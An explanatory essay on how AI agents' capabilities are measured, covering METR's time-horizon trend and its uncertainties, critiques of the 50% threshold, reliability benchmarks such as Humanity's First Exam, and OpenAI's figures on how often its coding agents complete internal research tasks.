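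METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows the earlier ones.

The horizon also doesn't apply to every kind of work. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons there differ in length, so the team that wants to automate its customer contracts can't use METR's curve to judge whether a model could handle a contract that takes a person two hours.

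Even for software tasks, the hours are those of a newcomer to the project rather than an employee who knows it. METR's researchers gave outside contractors a small set of real jobs from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict.

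Suppose a change to the company's old stock-control program takes an hour for a developer who has maintained it for years. GPT-5's curve gives a 66% chance of success on a one-hour task. But if METR's ratio held at this company, a contractor would need 5 to 18 hours, and the curve gives only 35% to 16% for tasks of that length. The ratio will vary between companies, and it should be smaller for code that an outsider can easily follow.

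A 50% success rate is an average over tasks the agent always passes, tasks it always fails, and tasks it passes only some of the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that gives an agent the same kind of job every week may therefore see a success rate well above or below 50%.

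### Measurements from 2025 to 2026

In March 2025, METR reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. A later revision of the paper puts the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. OpenAI's o3, the newest model in that version, had a horizon of 110 minutes, nearly twelve doublings above GPT-2's two seconds. o3's horizon was above the long-run trend, and the researchers suspected that growth had been faster since 2024.

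The seven-month figure is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) released a revised suite of 228 tasks in January of that year. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a task was confusing or easy to cheat on. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated how long the other 26 would take.

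For the same models, the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days on the new suite, compared with 165 on the old one. The trend line became steeper because the early points moved down and the late ones moved up. Two older versions of GPT-4 lost 35% and 57% of their time horizons, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. If the slope of GPT-5's success curve stayed at 0.56, the change of tasks alone would raise its predicted success on an eight-hour task from 26% to 34%.

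The starting date affects the doubling time even more than the task suite does. With the new estimates, the doubling time is 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. A forecaster who quotes one of these figures should also give the starting year.

In early March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The procedure had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

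By then the suite was running out of hard tasks. In February, only weeks after its release, a progress report from METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated. METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May, when it added Claude Mythos Preview.

The latest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November. The suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks, on which models did worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

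Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) compares the new results with a four-month doubling time that it wrongly attributes to "the original plot". The original figure was seven months, and four months is close to January's estimate for the period since 2023. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls within the January estimate's interval of 107 to 161 days, so it is not clear evidence that progress has sped up again. It does show that growth had not slowed by late 2026, on a suite with enough long tasks to detect a slowdown.

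However, a doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress. METR's curve assumes that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step for an AI as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both multiply the length by ten. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and used the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty varies with human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily with the logarithm of time outside that range. The step from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

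This makes part of the earlier growth look less impressive. By Lee's account, the best models went from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, and nearly all of that rise was across the flat stretch. The growth since then has all come in the range where longer tasks are harder for AI. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, which is 18 times o1's horizon, or one doubling every three and a half months.

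### Why estimates widen near the top of a suite

METR calculates its confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which estimates how much the time horizon could vary because of chance in choosing the tasks. It draws task families at random from the suite, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task, then fits the curve again. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval.

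| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 13 |

The first three rows are January's estimates, from before the correction. The interval Lee reports for Opus 4.6 covers 3.7 doublings. At one doubling every 131 days, that is about 16 months of progress, so the interval is too wide to show whether Opus 4.6 was ahead of or behind the trend.

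To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of it, including many that the model fails. Opus 4.6 passed some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had few failures from which to estimate the limit of its ability.

A model might pass nearly all the shorter tasks in a suite and exactly five of the ten longest. In about one redraw in 18, at least eight of the ten long tasks drawn will be ones the model passed. The model then appears to pass at least 80% of the longest tasks, and the fitted curve falls to 50% only at a length beyond any task tested. The upper end of Opus 4.6's interval, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. The lower end is closer to the estimate because the model's many successes on shorter tasks rule out a very short horizon.

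Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty in time horizon estimates. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times the estimate on the original suite and 2.3 times on the revised suite, which has 31 long tasks.

The interval allows for luck in the choice of tasks but not for errors in their lengths or in the shape of the curve. Alexander Barry examined both in a March note for METR (2026). In one test, he changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were better than the real ones. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so even a few careless failures there flatten the fitted curve, which then reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

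The horizon can also depend on a handful of tasks. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of the difference comes from a few RE-Bench problems that involve optimising code, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at. Contamination could also explain such a drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

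Human times are also noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded times probably have times that are too high by chance, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, though Barry couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

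Most of the alternatives Barry tried lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, and many raised the 80% horizons. The published estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. Barry still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

### Witkin's critique

The writer Nathan Witkin goes much further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that we can learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, because its tasks are contrived and its human times come from a very small and biased sample of people.

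METR largely concedes the point about the tasks, and Witkin credits it for doing so. METR's paper lists systematic differences between its tasks and real work. A program scores every task, so the tasks can't depend much on judgement. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with anyone. Few tasks involve a scarce resource or severe consequences for a mistake.

METR defends the trend by comparing messier and tidier tasks. Its researchers rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves. This is evidence that the trend isn't confined to the tidiest tasks. But even the messier tasks are scored automatically, so the comparison can't show whether the trend holds for work without automatic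 scoring.

METR's description of its human testers partly supports Witkin. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, unlike most working programmers. The samples are also small, with the longer tasks that METR timed in the original study averaging three or four successful attempts each. Based on Barry's estimate of the noise, four attempts are enough to estimate a typical task's length to within a factor of about 1.7. More attempts would reduce this random error, but they wouldn't correct the estimate if the testers as a group were unusually fast or slow.

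The effect of a biased group of testers depends on the kind of bias. Suppose METR's testers take twice as long as typical professionals on every task. Every model's horizon is then twice what it should be, but the doubling time is still right, because the whole line moves up with the same slope. METR's researchers make a similar argument about errors as large as a factor of ten. Such an error would shift the trend by 3.3 doublings, which is nearly two years at the old doubling time of seven months and one year at 3.6 months.

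The trend would be wrong if the bias varied with task length. If testers took twice as long as professionals on short tasks but eight times as long on long ones, horizons would appear to grow faster than they did. METR's researchers ran into this kind of problem when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real open-source software. Its time estimates are for an engineer who already knows the code, and they seem to be especially low for the easiest repairs. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks over the same period, and the researchers think the low estimates may partly explain the difference.

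Witkin's objection to the human times is therefore most serious for the longest tasks, where METR relies mainly on estimates. If METR consistently misjudged how long week-long tasks take, the error would affect only the newest models' results, and nobody would notice it in the older data. METR could address this by paying people to complete more of the long tasks, but each successful attempt at a 40-hour task takes a skilled person a week.

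"Almost nothing" is still too strong. The agents attempt the same tasks regardless of who timed them, and newer models pass many long tasks that older ones failed. A critic can doubt that a task takes 12 hours and still accept that Opus 4.6 solves harder software problems than GPT-5. Witkin's criticism is stronger against people who treat the graph as a forecast of when AI will replace office workers, since METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs.

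### Using the trend and a single model's figure

METR's researchers have more confidence in the trend than in any one model's horizon. If the two-hour tasks in a suite happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long, but the errors largely cancel when comparing models over time. The trend is good evidence that AI agents can now do much longer software tasks of the kind a program can check, and that the length of those tasks has grown roughly exponentially.

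So a company shouldn't plan as if an agent's current limit on such tasks were permanent. If a trial fails this winter because the jobs are about twice as long as the agent can handle, it makes sense to repeat it in the spring or summer. The trend is a weaker guide to how soon agents will manage work without a clear test of success. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolating it greatly overestimates what AI now does on real research inside AI companies.

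Long-range forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. In 2025, METR's researchers extrapolated the long-run trend and projected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, by mid-2029. GPT-6 Astra reached a horizon of one working week in September 2026, about two doublings short of a month. At 3.6 months per doubling, a model would reach one month around April 2027, and even at the old seven-month rate it would do so by the end of 2027.

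A single model's time horizon supports a rougher judgement. METR has published horizons for o3 of 92, 94, 110 and 121 minutes as it changed its tasks and methods, and it got 78 minutes when it ran the old tasks on new testing software. All five figures are within o3's confidence interval. A buyer can conclude that o3 handles tasks of one to three hours about half the time, but the exact number of minutes means little.

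When comparing two models, a buyer should take both figures from the same version of the suite. GPT-5's horizon was about 1.5 times o3's on the old suite and about 1.8 times on the revised one, but comparing GPT-5's original 138 minutes with o3's revised 121 makes GPT-5 look only slightly better. Overlapping confidence intervals don't rule out a real difference, because both models attempted the same tasks and share much of the same error.

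For a model near the top of METR's suite, the lower end of the interval is the most useful number. Opus 4.6's results are good evidence that its horizon is at least five hours, but weak evidence for any particular figure above that. METR doesn't test every model, so a buyer may find no figure. In May 2026, METR's page listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a time horizon.

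## Average success and dependable success

METR's 50% time horizon is an average over many tasks and attempts. A company that sends each customer one contract is concerned more narrowly with whether the model will get that contract right and would get it right again tomorrow.

### Three ways to count repeated attempts

Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass^k, which measures consistency, is the share it solves in all *k* attempts. If the model has the same chance *p* of solving each task, and attempts are independent, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k is *p*ᵏ.

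Real tasks vary in difficulty, so two agents with the same average can differ a great deal on the other measures. These three imaginary agents all average 50%:

| What the tasks are like for the agent | Average success | At least one of four attempts | All four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task is a coin toss | 50% | 94% | 6% |
| It always solves half and never solves the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
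| It always solves a third, never solves a third, and the rest are coin tosses | 50% | 65% | 35% |

The last row resembles GPT-5's results on tasks near its time horizon, although METR doesn't give the success rate within the third of tasks with mixed results. "Always" here means success on all six attempts. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would succeed on all six for 53% of tasks, so GPT-5 would probably fail some of its "always" tasks if it attempted them more times.

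Other models show the same clustering. Nguyen and Fithian found that when 26 AIs repeatedly attempted METR's tasks, 83% of the sets of attempts were unanimous, meaning all passes or all failures. If the attempts had been independent, with the success rates that a fitted curve predicts from task length, only about 60% would have been unanimous. One attempt at a task is therefore good evidence of how the next will go.

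### Retrying and sorting

Suppose an agent fixes bugs in the old stock-control program, and a set of automatic tests catches every wrong fix. If each attempt at a bug has an independent 50% chance of success, the company should let the agent retry. It will need two attempts per bug on average and will fix 94% of bugs within four. If instead the agent can't fix half the bugs at all, retrying those only adds cost, and the company should identify them and give them to a programmer.

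With a mixture like GPT-5's, the company won't know at first which kind of bug it has, but each failure makes it more likely that the bug is impossible. An agent fails three times in a row on every impossible bug but on only one in eight coin-toss bugs. If the two kinds are equally common, a bug that the agent has failed to fix three times has an 89% chance of being impossible. A sensible rule is to hand the bug to a person after two or three failures.

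Retrying works only if a person or a test can identify a successful attempt. Automatic tests can do this with little effort for some bugs, but a lawyer would have to read every new draft of a contract. The at-least-once figure can therefore be nearly useless for work that takes a lot of effort to check.

Sorting works only if the company can tell beforehand which tasks an agent will do well. The kind of work is often a usable guide. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. A separate breakdown by kind of work gives 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. A manager could hand over the monitoring first and leave the serving code with engineers. The agent would still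 need supervision, because 79% is also an average and means that about one monitoring task in five fails.

### Claude Opus 4.6 at higher success rates

Thomas Kwa writes in his January 2026 clarification for METR that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, if failures matter a lot and are hard to detect. METR publishes horizons only for 50% and 80%, so a 98% horizon would have to be extrapolated.

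Claude Opus 4.6 is a useful example because METR has examined its curve closely, although Kinniment and colleagues have since reported on newer models. Its 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes (719 minutes), and its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes. In METR's logistic curve, the odds of success are inversely proportional to a power of the task's length. The odds are one to one at the 50% horizon and four to one at the 80% horizon, so the power is ln 4 / ln(719/70), or about 0.6.

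The curve reaches a 95% success rate, or odds of 19 to one, at a task length of about 5 minutes. It reaches 99%, or odds of 99 to one, at 19 seconds, and 99.9% at 0.4 seconds, which is too short to count as a task.

The 19-second figure is unreliable. The curve has only two parameters, so its upper end depends partly on how the agent did on much harder tasks. Kwa points out that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when it gets better at tasks it usually fails, because the fitted curve becomes shallower. Opus 4.5's horizons were first measured at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and only 27 minutes for 80%, and the 80% figure was about the same as for older models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* inferred that the model does well mainly on longer tasks. That may be true, but some of the contrast could come from the curve, or from a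 fitting mistake that had generally lowered 80% horizons until METR corrected it in March 2026.

A few easy tasks can also change the result substantially. Barry's test, in which Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, produces a steeper curve. Extending that curve gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, more than ten times the original 19 seconds.

Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, whereas METR's revised suite had 228 tasks in total. With 300 tasks, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time would fail about three, which is barely enough to estimate its failure rate. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would come out as zero. The short tasks needed to measure a 99% horizon are also harder to design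 and to time people on, according to METR.

Barry cites research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks about once in every 100 to 200 attempts, so perfection is the wrong standard for even the shortest tasks.

### Ord's constant failure rate

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would take. Its success rate then falls with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon, *h*, is its half-life:

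success rate on a task of length *t* = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

A task might behave like this if it were a long chain of steps and one failed step ruined the whole. That would explain why an agent with a time horizon of one day can't simply do two days' work in a row. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both.

The horizon at any success rate *p* is *h* × ln *p* / ln 0.5. This makes the 80% horizon 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or about a third, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Opus 4.6, the two curves start from the same 12 hours and separate quickly:

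| Success rate | METR's logistic curve | Ord's constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes | 3 hours 51 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 99% | 19 seconds | 10 minutes |

Published 80% horizons are shorter than Ord's model predicts. The first version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put them at roughly a fifth of the 50% horizons. The ratio was 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, and Ord considered that close enough to his prediction given the noise. It was 0.18 for GPT-5 and 0.10 for Opus 4.6. These ratios alone can't refute Ord's model, because METR calculates its 80% horizons from a logistic curve, which already assumes a different shape from Ord's.

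A better test is to fit rival curves to the agents' actual passes and fails, as Hamilton (2026) did. He used the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machine parts survive:

success rate on a task of length *t* = e^(−(*t*/λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the scale and κ determines whether the failure rate changes as the task goes on. The rate is constant when κ is 1, which gives Ord's curve, and falls when κ is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Because of these results, Ord withdrew the constant rate in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Agents do better than the constant-rate model predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

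A mixture of easy and hard tasks probably accounts for a good part of the decline in failure rate, since agents usually pass every repeated attempt at a task or fail every one. Suppose each task has its own constant failure rate. The hard tasks bring down the average success rate at short lengths, while the easy ones keep it up at long lengths, so the pooled failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant within every task. Ord had warned of this effect in his first paper. The decline could also mean that an agent that survives the early part of a task has understood it and is less likely to fail later. People would then be better than agents at recovering from mistakes, since their failure rate falls faster. Both explanations would produce the same curve, and METR's data record only whether an agent passed, not when it went wrong.

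For a buyer who needs a 99% success rate, the choice between the Weibull and logistic curves matters more than the explanation. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for seven others. The two curves give nearly the same horizons for success rates between 20% and 80%. At 99%, according to Ord, the Weibull horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one, and the data don't show which is right. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart on very easy tasks could take more than 10,000 such tasks.

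### The objection to 50%

Gary Marcus made the popular version of this complaint in May 2026, when METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm online. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he calls 50% an arbitrary and low bar. He argues that reliability has been the main problem with generative AI and that a graph based on only 50% success doesn't address it. He adds that there are no data at 95% or 99%, so nobody knows whether the same growth holds there. He also disputes that Mythos had "broken" the graph, because METR's tasks would still be hard enough to test it at a higher success rate.

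The argument for using 50% is that it is the easiest point to measure. An agent has plenty of both passes and fails around that point, and its success rate changes fastest with task length there. A modest number of tasks can therefore locate the 50% point, but the 99% point depends on a handful of failures. The choice of 50% also seems to make little difference to the growth rate. Ord's half-life paper notes that in the original study, 50% horizons doubled every 212 days and 80% horizons every 213.

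This is a good defence of METR's choice, but it doesn't help someone who needs dependable work. Marcus is right that the 50% graph can't show whether a model is reliable enough to work unsupervised. He is less convincing on the headroom, because a stricter threshold relies on a part of the curve that METR can't measure as well.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If they do, and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a 99% horizon would reach 12 hours just under two years after Opus 4.6's 50% horizon did on Ord's original curve, and more than three years after on the logistic one. A company planning to remove human review can't treat either estimate as a forecast, but both suggest that models reach a headline horizon well before they can dependably do work of that length.

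### Humanity's First Exam

High success rates are easier to study with questions that take seconds, because a model can answer hundreds of them many times. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading developers this way. The benchmark, which Google released on 24 November, has 544 questions, some with images. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

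The researchers collected social-media posts in which people showed new models making elementary mistakes, then wrote fresh questions that each tested one basic skill, such as counting objects or following a formatting rule. A question had to be simple to explain, easy for a person without special knowledge, and embarrassing for an AI to get wrong. At least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also had to fail it at least once in four attempts. The researchers built a family of four close variants from each accepted question. The models answer in a single turn without tools, so the harness has little effect on the result.

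The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The stricter measure requires a model to answer all four variants in a family correctly on each of four attempts. On that measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

A model that got each answer right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because the errors cluster in certain families, much as agents' failures cluster in certain METR tasks. But the five models also solved every family when they needed only one success in four attempts. Unlike GPT-5, which apparently couldn't do some tasks at all, these models can answer the questions but sometimes get them wrong. Retrying would help if someone noticed the mistake, but people are unlikely to double-check the answer to a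 question this easy.

The gap was far larger for some of the smaller, faster models that companies use for cheap bulk work. Even the least consistent of the 12 models in Kelly and colleagues' main comparison could solve at least 98.5% of families at least once in four attempts, but its consistency score was 18.6%. A buyer who tried such a model a few times and saw it succeed could easily overrate it.

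The designers chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the 86% does not estimate how often models fail in everyday use. The figure will probably date quickly too. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over the previous six months and invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models still fail.

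The kinds of error may be more useful to a practitioner than the score. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text and symbols. A company whose model misreads scanned contracts may therefore gain little by paying for more reasoning. It should test scans separately from typed documents and run each test several times, since a model that reads a faint signature date correctly once may misread it the next time.

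## How far results on test tasks carry over to real work

A model can pass a test every time and still do badly at work, because the work differs from the test. Suppose the company with the old stock-control program wants an agent to deal with orders that arrive after 17:00, which the program silently rejects. A benchmark version of the job might be to change the cutoff from 17:00 to 18:00 without breaking a given set of 40 tests. The real request is more likely to be a message from the sales manager saying that orders keep vanishing and asking someone to fix it.

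An agent that gets this message has to discover that there is a cutoff and that somebody chose 5:00 because the last lorry leaves at 5:30. It can't tell whether the sales manager wants a later cutoff or just a warning on the screen, and the warehouse manager has to agree to either. A careless change to the live program could send customers their goods twice. The new code might also pass all 40 tests but be so tangled that the next programmer can't follow it.

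Lee points out that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, that goals may change while people work, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well. Benchmarks leave out most of these difficulties, partly because a program has to score the results. METR's March 2025 announcement of the time horizon, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, acknowledged that the models of the time couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance.

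The way developers train models makes the difference larger. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for successful attempts, which is easiest when a program can recognise success immediately. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have sped up in the same way. So models are likely to improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark.

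### When people judge the work

METR compared messier and tidier tasks and found that models improved at similar rates on both, but a program scored all the tasks. Someone has to examine the work itself to learn how much automatic scoring misses.

SWE-bench, a set of repairs to open-source software, counts a repair as correct if it passes the project's tests. A METR study listed in its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that many of the repairs that pass would not be merged (accepted into the project's main code). A maintainer might turn down a working repair because it is hard to read or repeats existing code.

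Even a moderate rejection rate can greatly shorten a time horizon, because an agent's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. GPT-5's original curve gives it a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. If maintainers accepted two-thirds of the changes that pass the tests, whatever the task's length, GPT-5 would have to pass the tests 75% of the time for half of its work to be accepted. It does that only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes, which would be its new 50% horizon. It would have no 80% horizon, because maintainers would accept at most 67% of its work.

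In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported on tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But the summary also says METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

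These two statements can both be true, though they seem to conflict and press accounts have emphasised one or the other. They are compatible if a design only has to be minimally competent to meet the bar, since METR's staff might still have no use for such a design. On either reading, models have become a good deal better at designing evaluations but cannot yet replace the people who do it.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This matters outside philosophy because a company that asks a model to pick the strongest of several proposals also needs it to judge arguments without an answer key.

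Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Each result takes a skilled reviewer's time, and reviewers often disagree, as GDPval's graders did. The ratings also have no natural unit, so while METR can calculate how often a time horizon doubles, nobody can say how many doublings separate "clearly below the bar" from "borderline above" it.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI

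OpenAI has more direct evidence, because its researchers give tasks to coding agents throughout the day. The November edition of its *Research acceleration* series estimates that the agents' success rate without human intervention rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

The kind of work matters at least as much as its length. The table combines OpenAI's estimates for particular jobs with the broader categories in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. All are for August to October 2026, and the rows may overlap:

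| Work given to agents | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

Both kinds of software work in the table are in its lower half, even though writing code is the best-known use of these agents. An agent that monitors a training run mostly has to notice and report problems. An agent that writes serving code has to fit that code into a large system that other people depend on, which is closer to changing the stock-control program.

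OpenAI described how it produced these figures in September, in the first post of the series. It grouped tasks by an estimate of how long a person would take, whereas METR times people. An AI classifier examined the agents' work and decided whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and left points off its chart of monthly success rates if they had fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

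Excluding uncertain outcomes can distort a success rate. If the classifier labels 37 of 100 tasks as successes, 43 as failures and 20 as uncertain, the reported rate is 37 out of 80, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. The classifier may also rate work too highly, as the Center for AI Safety's AI judge did with freelance projects. TechRadar reports that work at OpenAI that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

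The November figures use an updated method, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise may not come only from better agents. For example, if a team's tasks were split evenly between monitoring and serving code, the rates in the table would give an average of 52%. Moving to three-quarters monitoring would raise that average to about 66% with the same agent.

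The doubling from 23% to 46% could also understate the agents' progress. OpenAI says that its researchers have been delegating higher-level and longer tasks over time, and the tasks within each band of lengths may have become harder too.

Finally, success without intervention is a strict standard. In the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. Counting those successes would more than double the success rate for tasks of that length. A company with staff to steer an agent could get much more work out of it than one would expect from the unaided success rate, though it would have to pay for their time.

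### Naam's comparison of work and benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data and a similar chart from Google to argue that METR's graph is badly misleading about real work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI one, and he says the gap is growing.

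The ratios imply benchmark horizons of roughly six hours for Google's models and nine for OpenAI's. Naam estimated these horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from METR's tests, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the index. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Using that figure would reduce the gaps to about 27-fold and 15-fold. These smaller ratios may be too low because Mythos Preview is older than the models in use this autumn, but they show how much the gaps depend on the extrapolation.

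OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check of the work side. Success rates at two task lengths are enough to fix METR's logistic curve. Treating OpenAI's two bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric middle of each) gives these horizons for unaided work:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

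The October figure for 80% success matches Naam's exactly, though this is partly luck, because he had adjusted OpenAI's number upwards. At 50% success the gap is still big, but only about half of Naam's 33. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon on METR's tasks is about a working week, or 40 hours, which is 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes in the table.

In the 50% row, the horizon also grows much faster, doubling about every five months. METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months, so the gap would still have widened by a factor of about 1.5 between March and October. The 80% horizon hardly changed, and rounding in OpenAI's percentages could account for the whole difference between 13 and 16 minutes. Naam is probably right that the gap is growing, but he chose the 80% success rate, at which the growth at work looks slowest. That rate also falls outside the two bands, so the table's 80% figures are extrapolated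 from much longer tasks.

Errors in the estimated task lengths could make the 80% horizon too short. Some tasks labelled two to four hours will really take a person 40 minutes, and others will take ten hours. Mixing them makes success appear to fall more slowly with task length than it really does. On this flatter curve, the 80% horizon is further below the 50% horizon.

Unclear requests have a similar effect. METR removes tasks that turn out to be confusing, while a busy researcher may give an agent a job that nobody could do as described. If 10% of requests were impossible, the agent would have to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve as flat as October's, that would divide the 80% horizon by almost three, but the 50% horizon by only 1.4. Naam raised his OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faults in the agents' tools, and says the uncertainty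 doesn't change his conclusions much. His nine-minute figure for Google doesn't appear to include the same adjustment.

A comparison of an agent's ability at work with its ability on a benchmark should leave out impossible requests, but a manager estimating how much delegated work will get finished should include them, because staff will keep making them.

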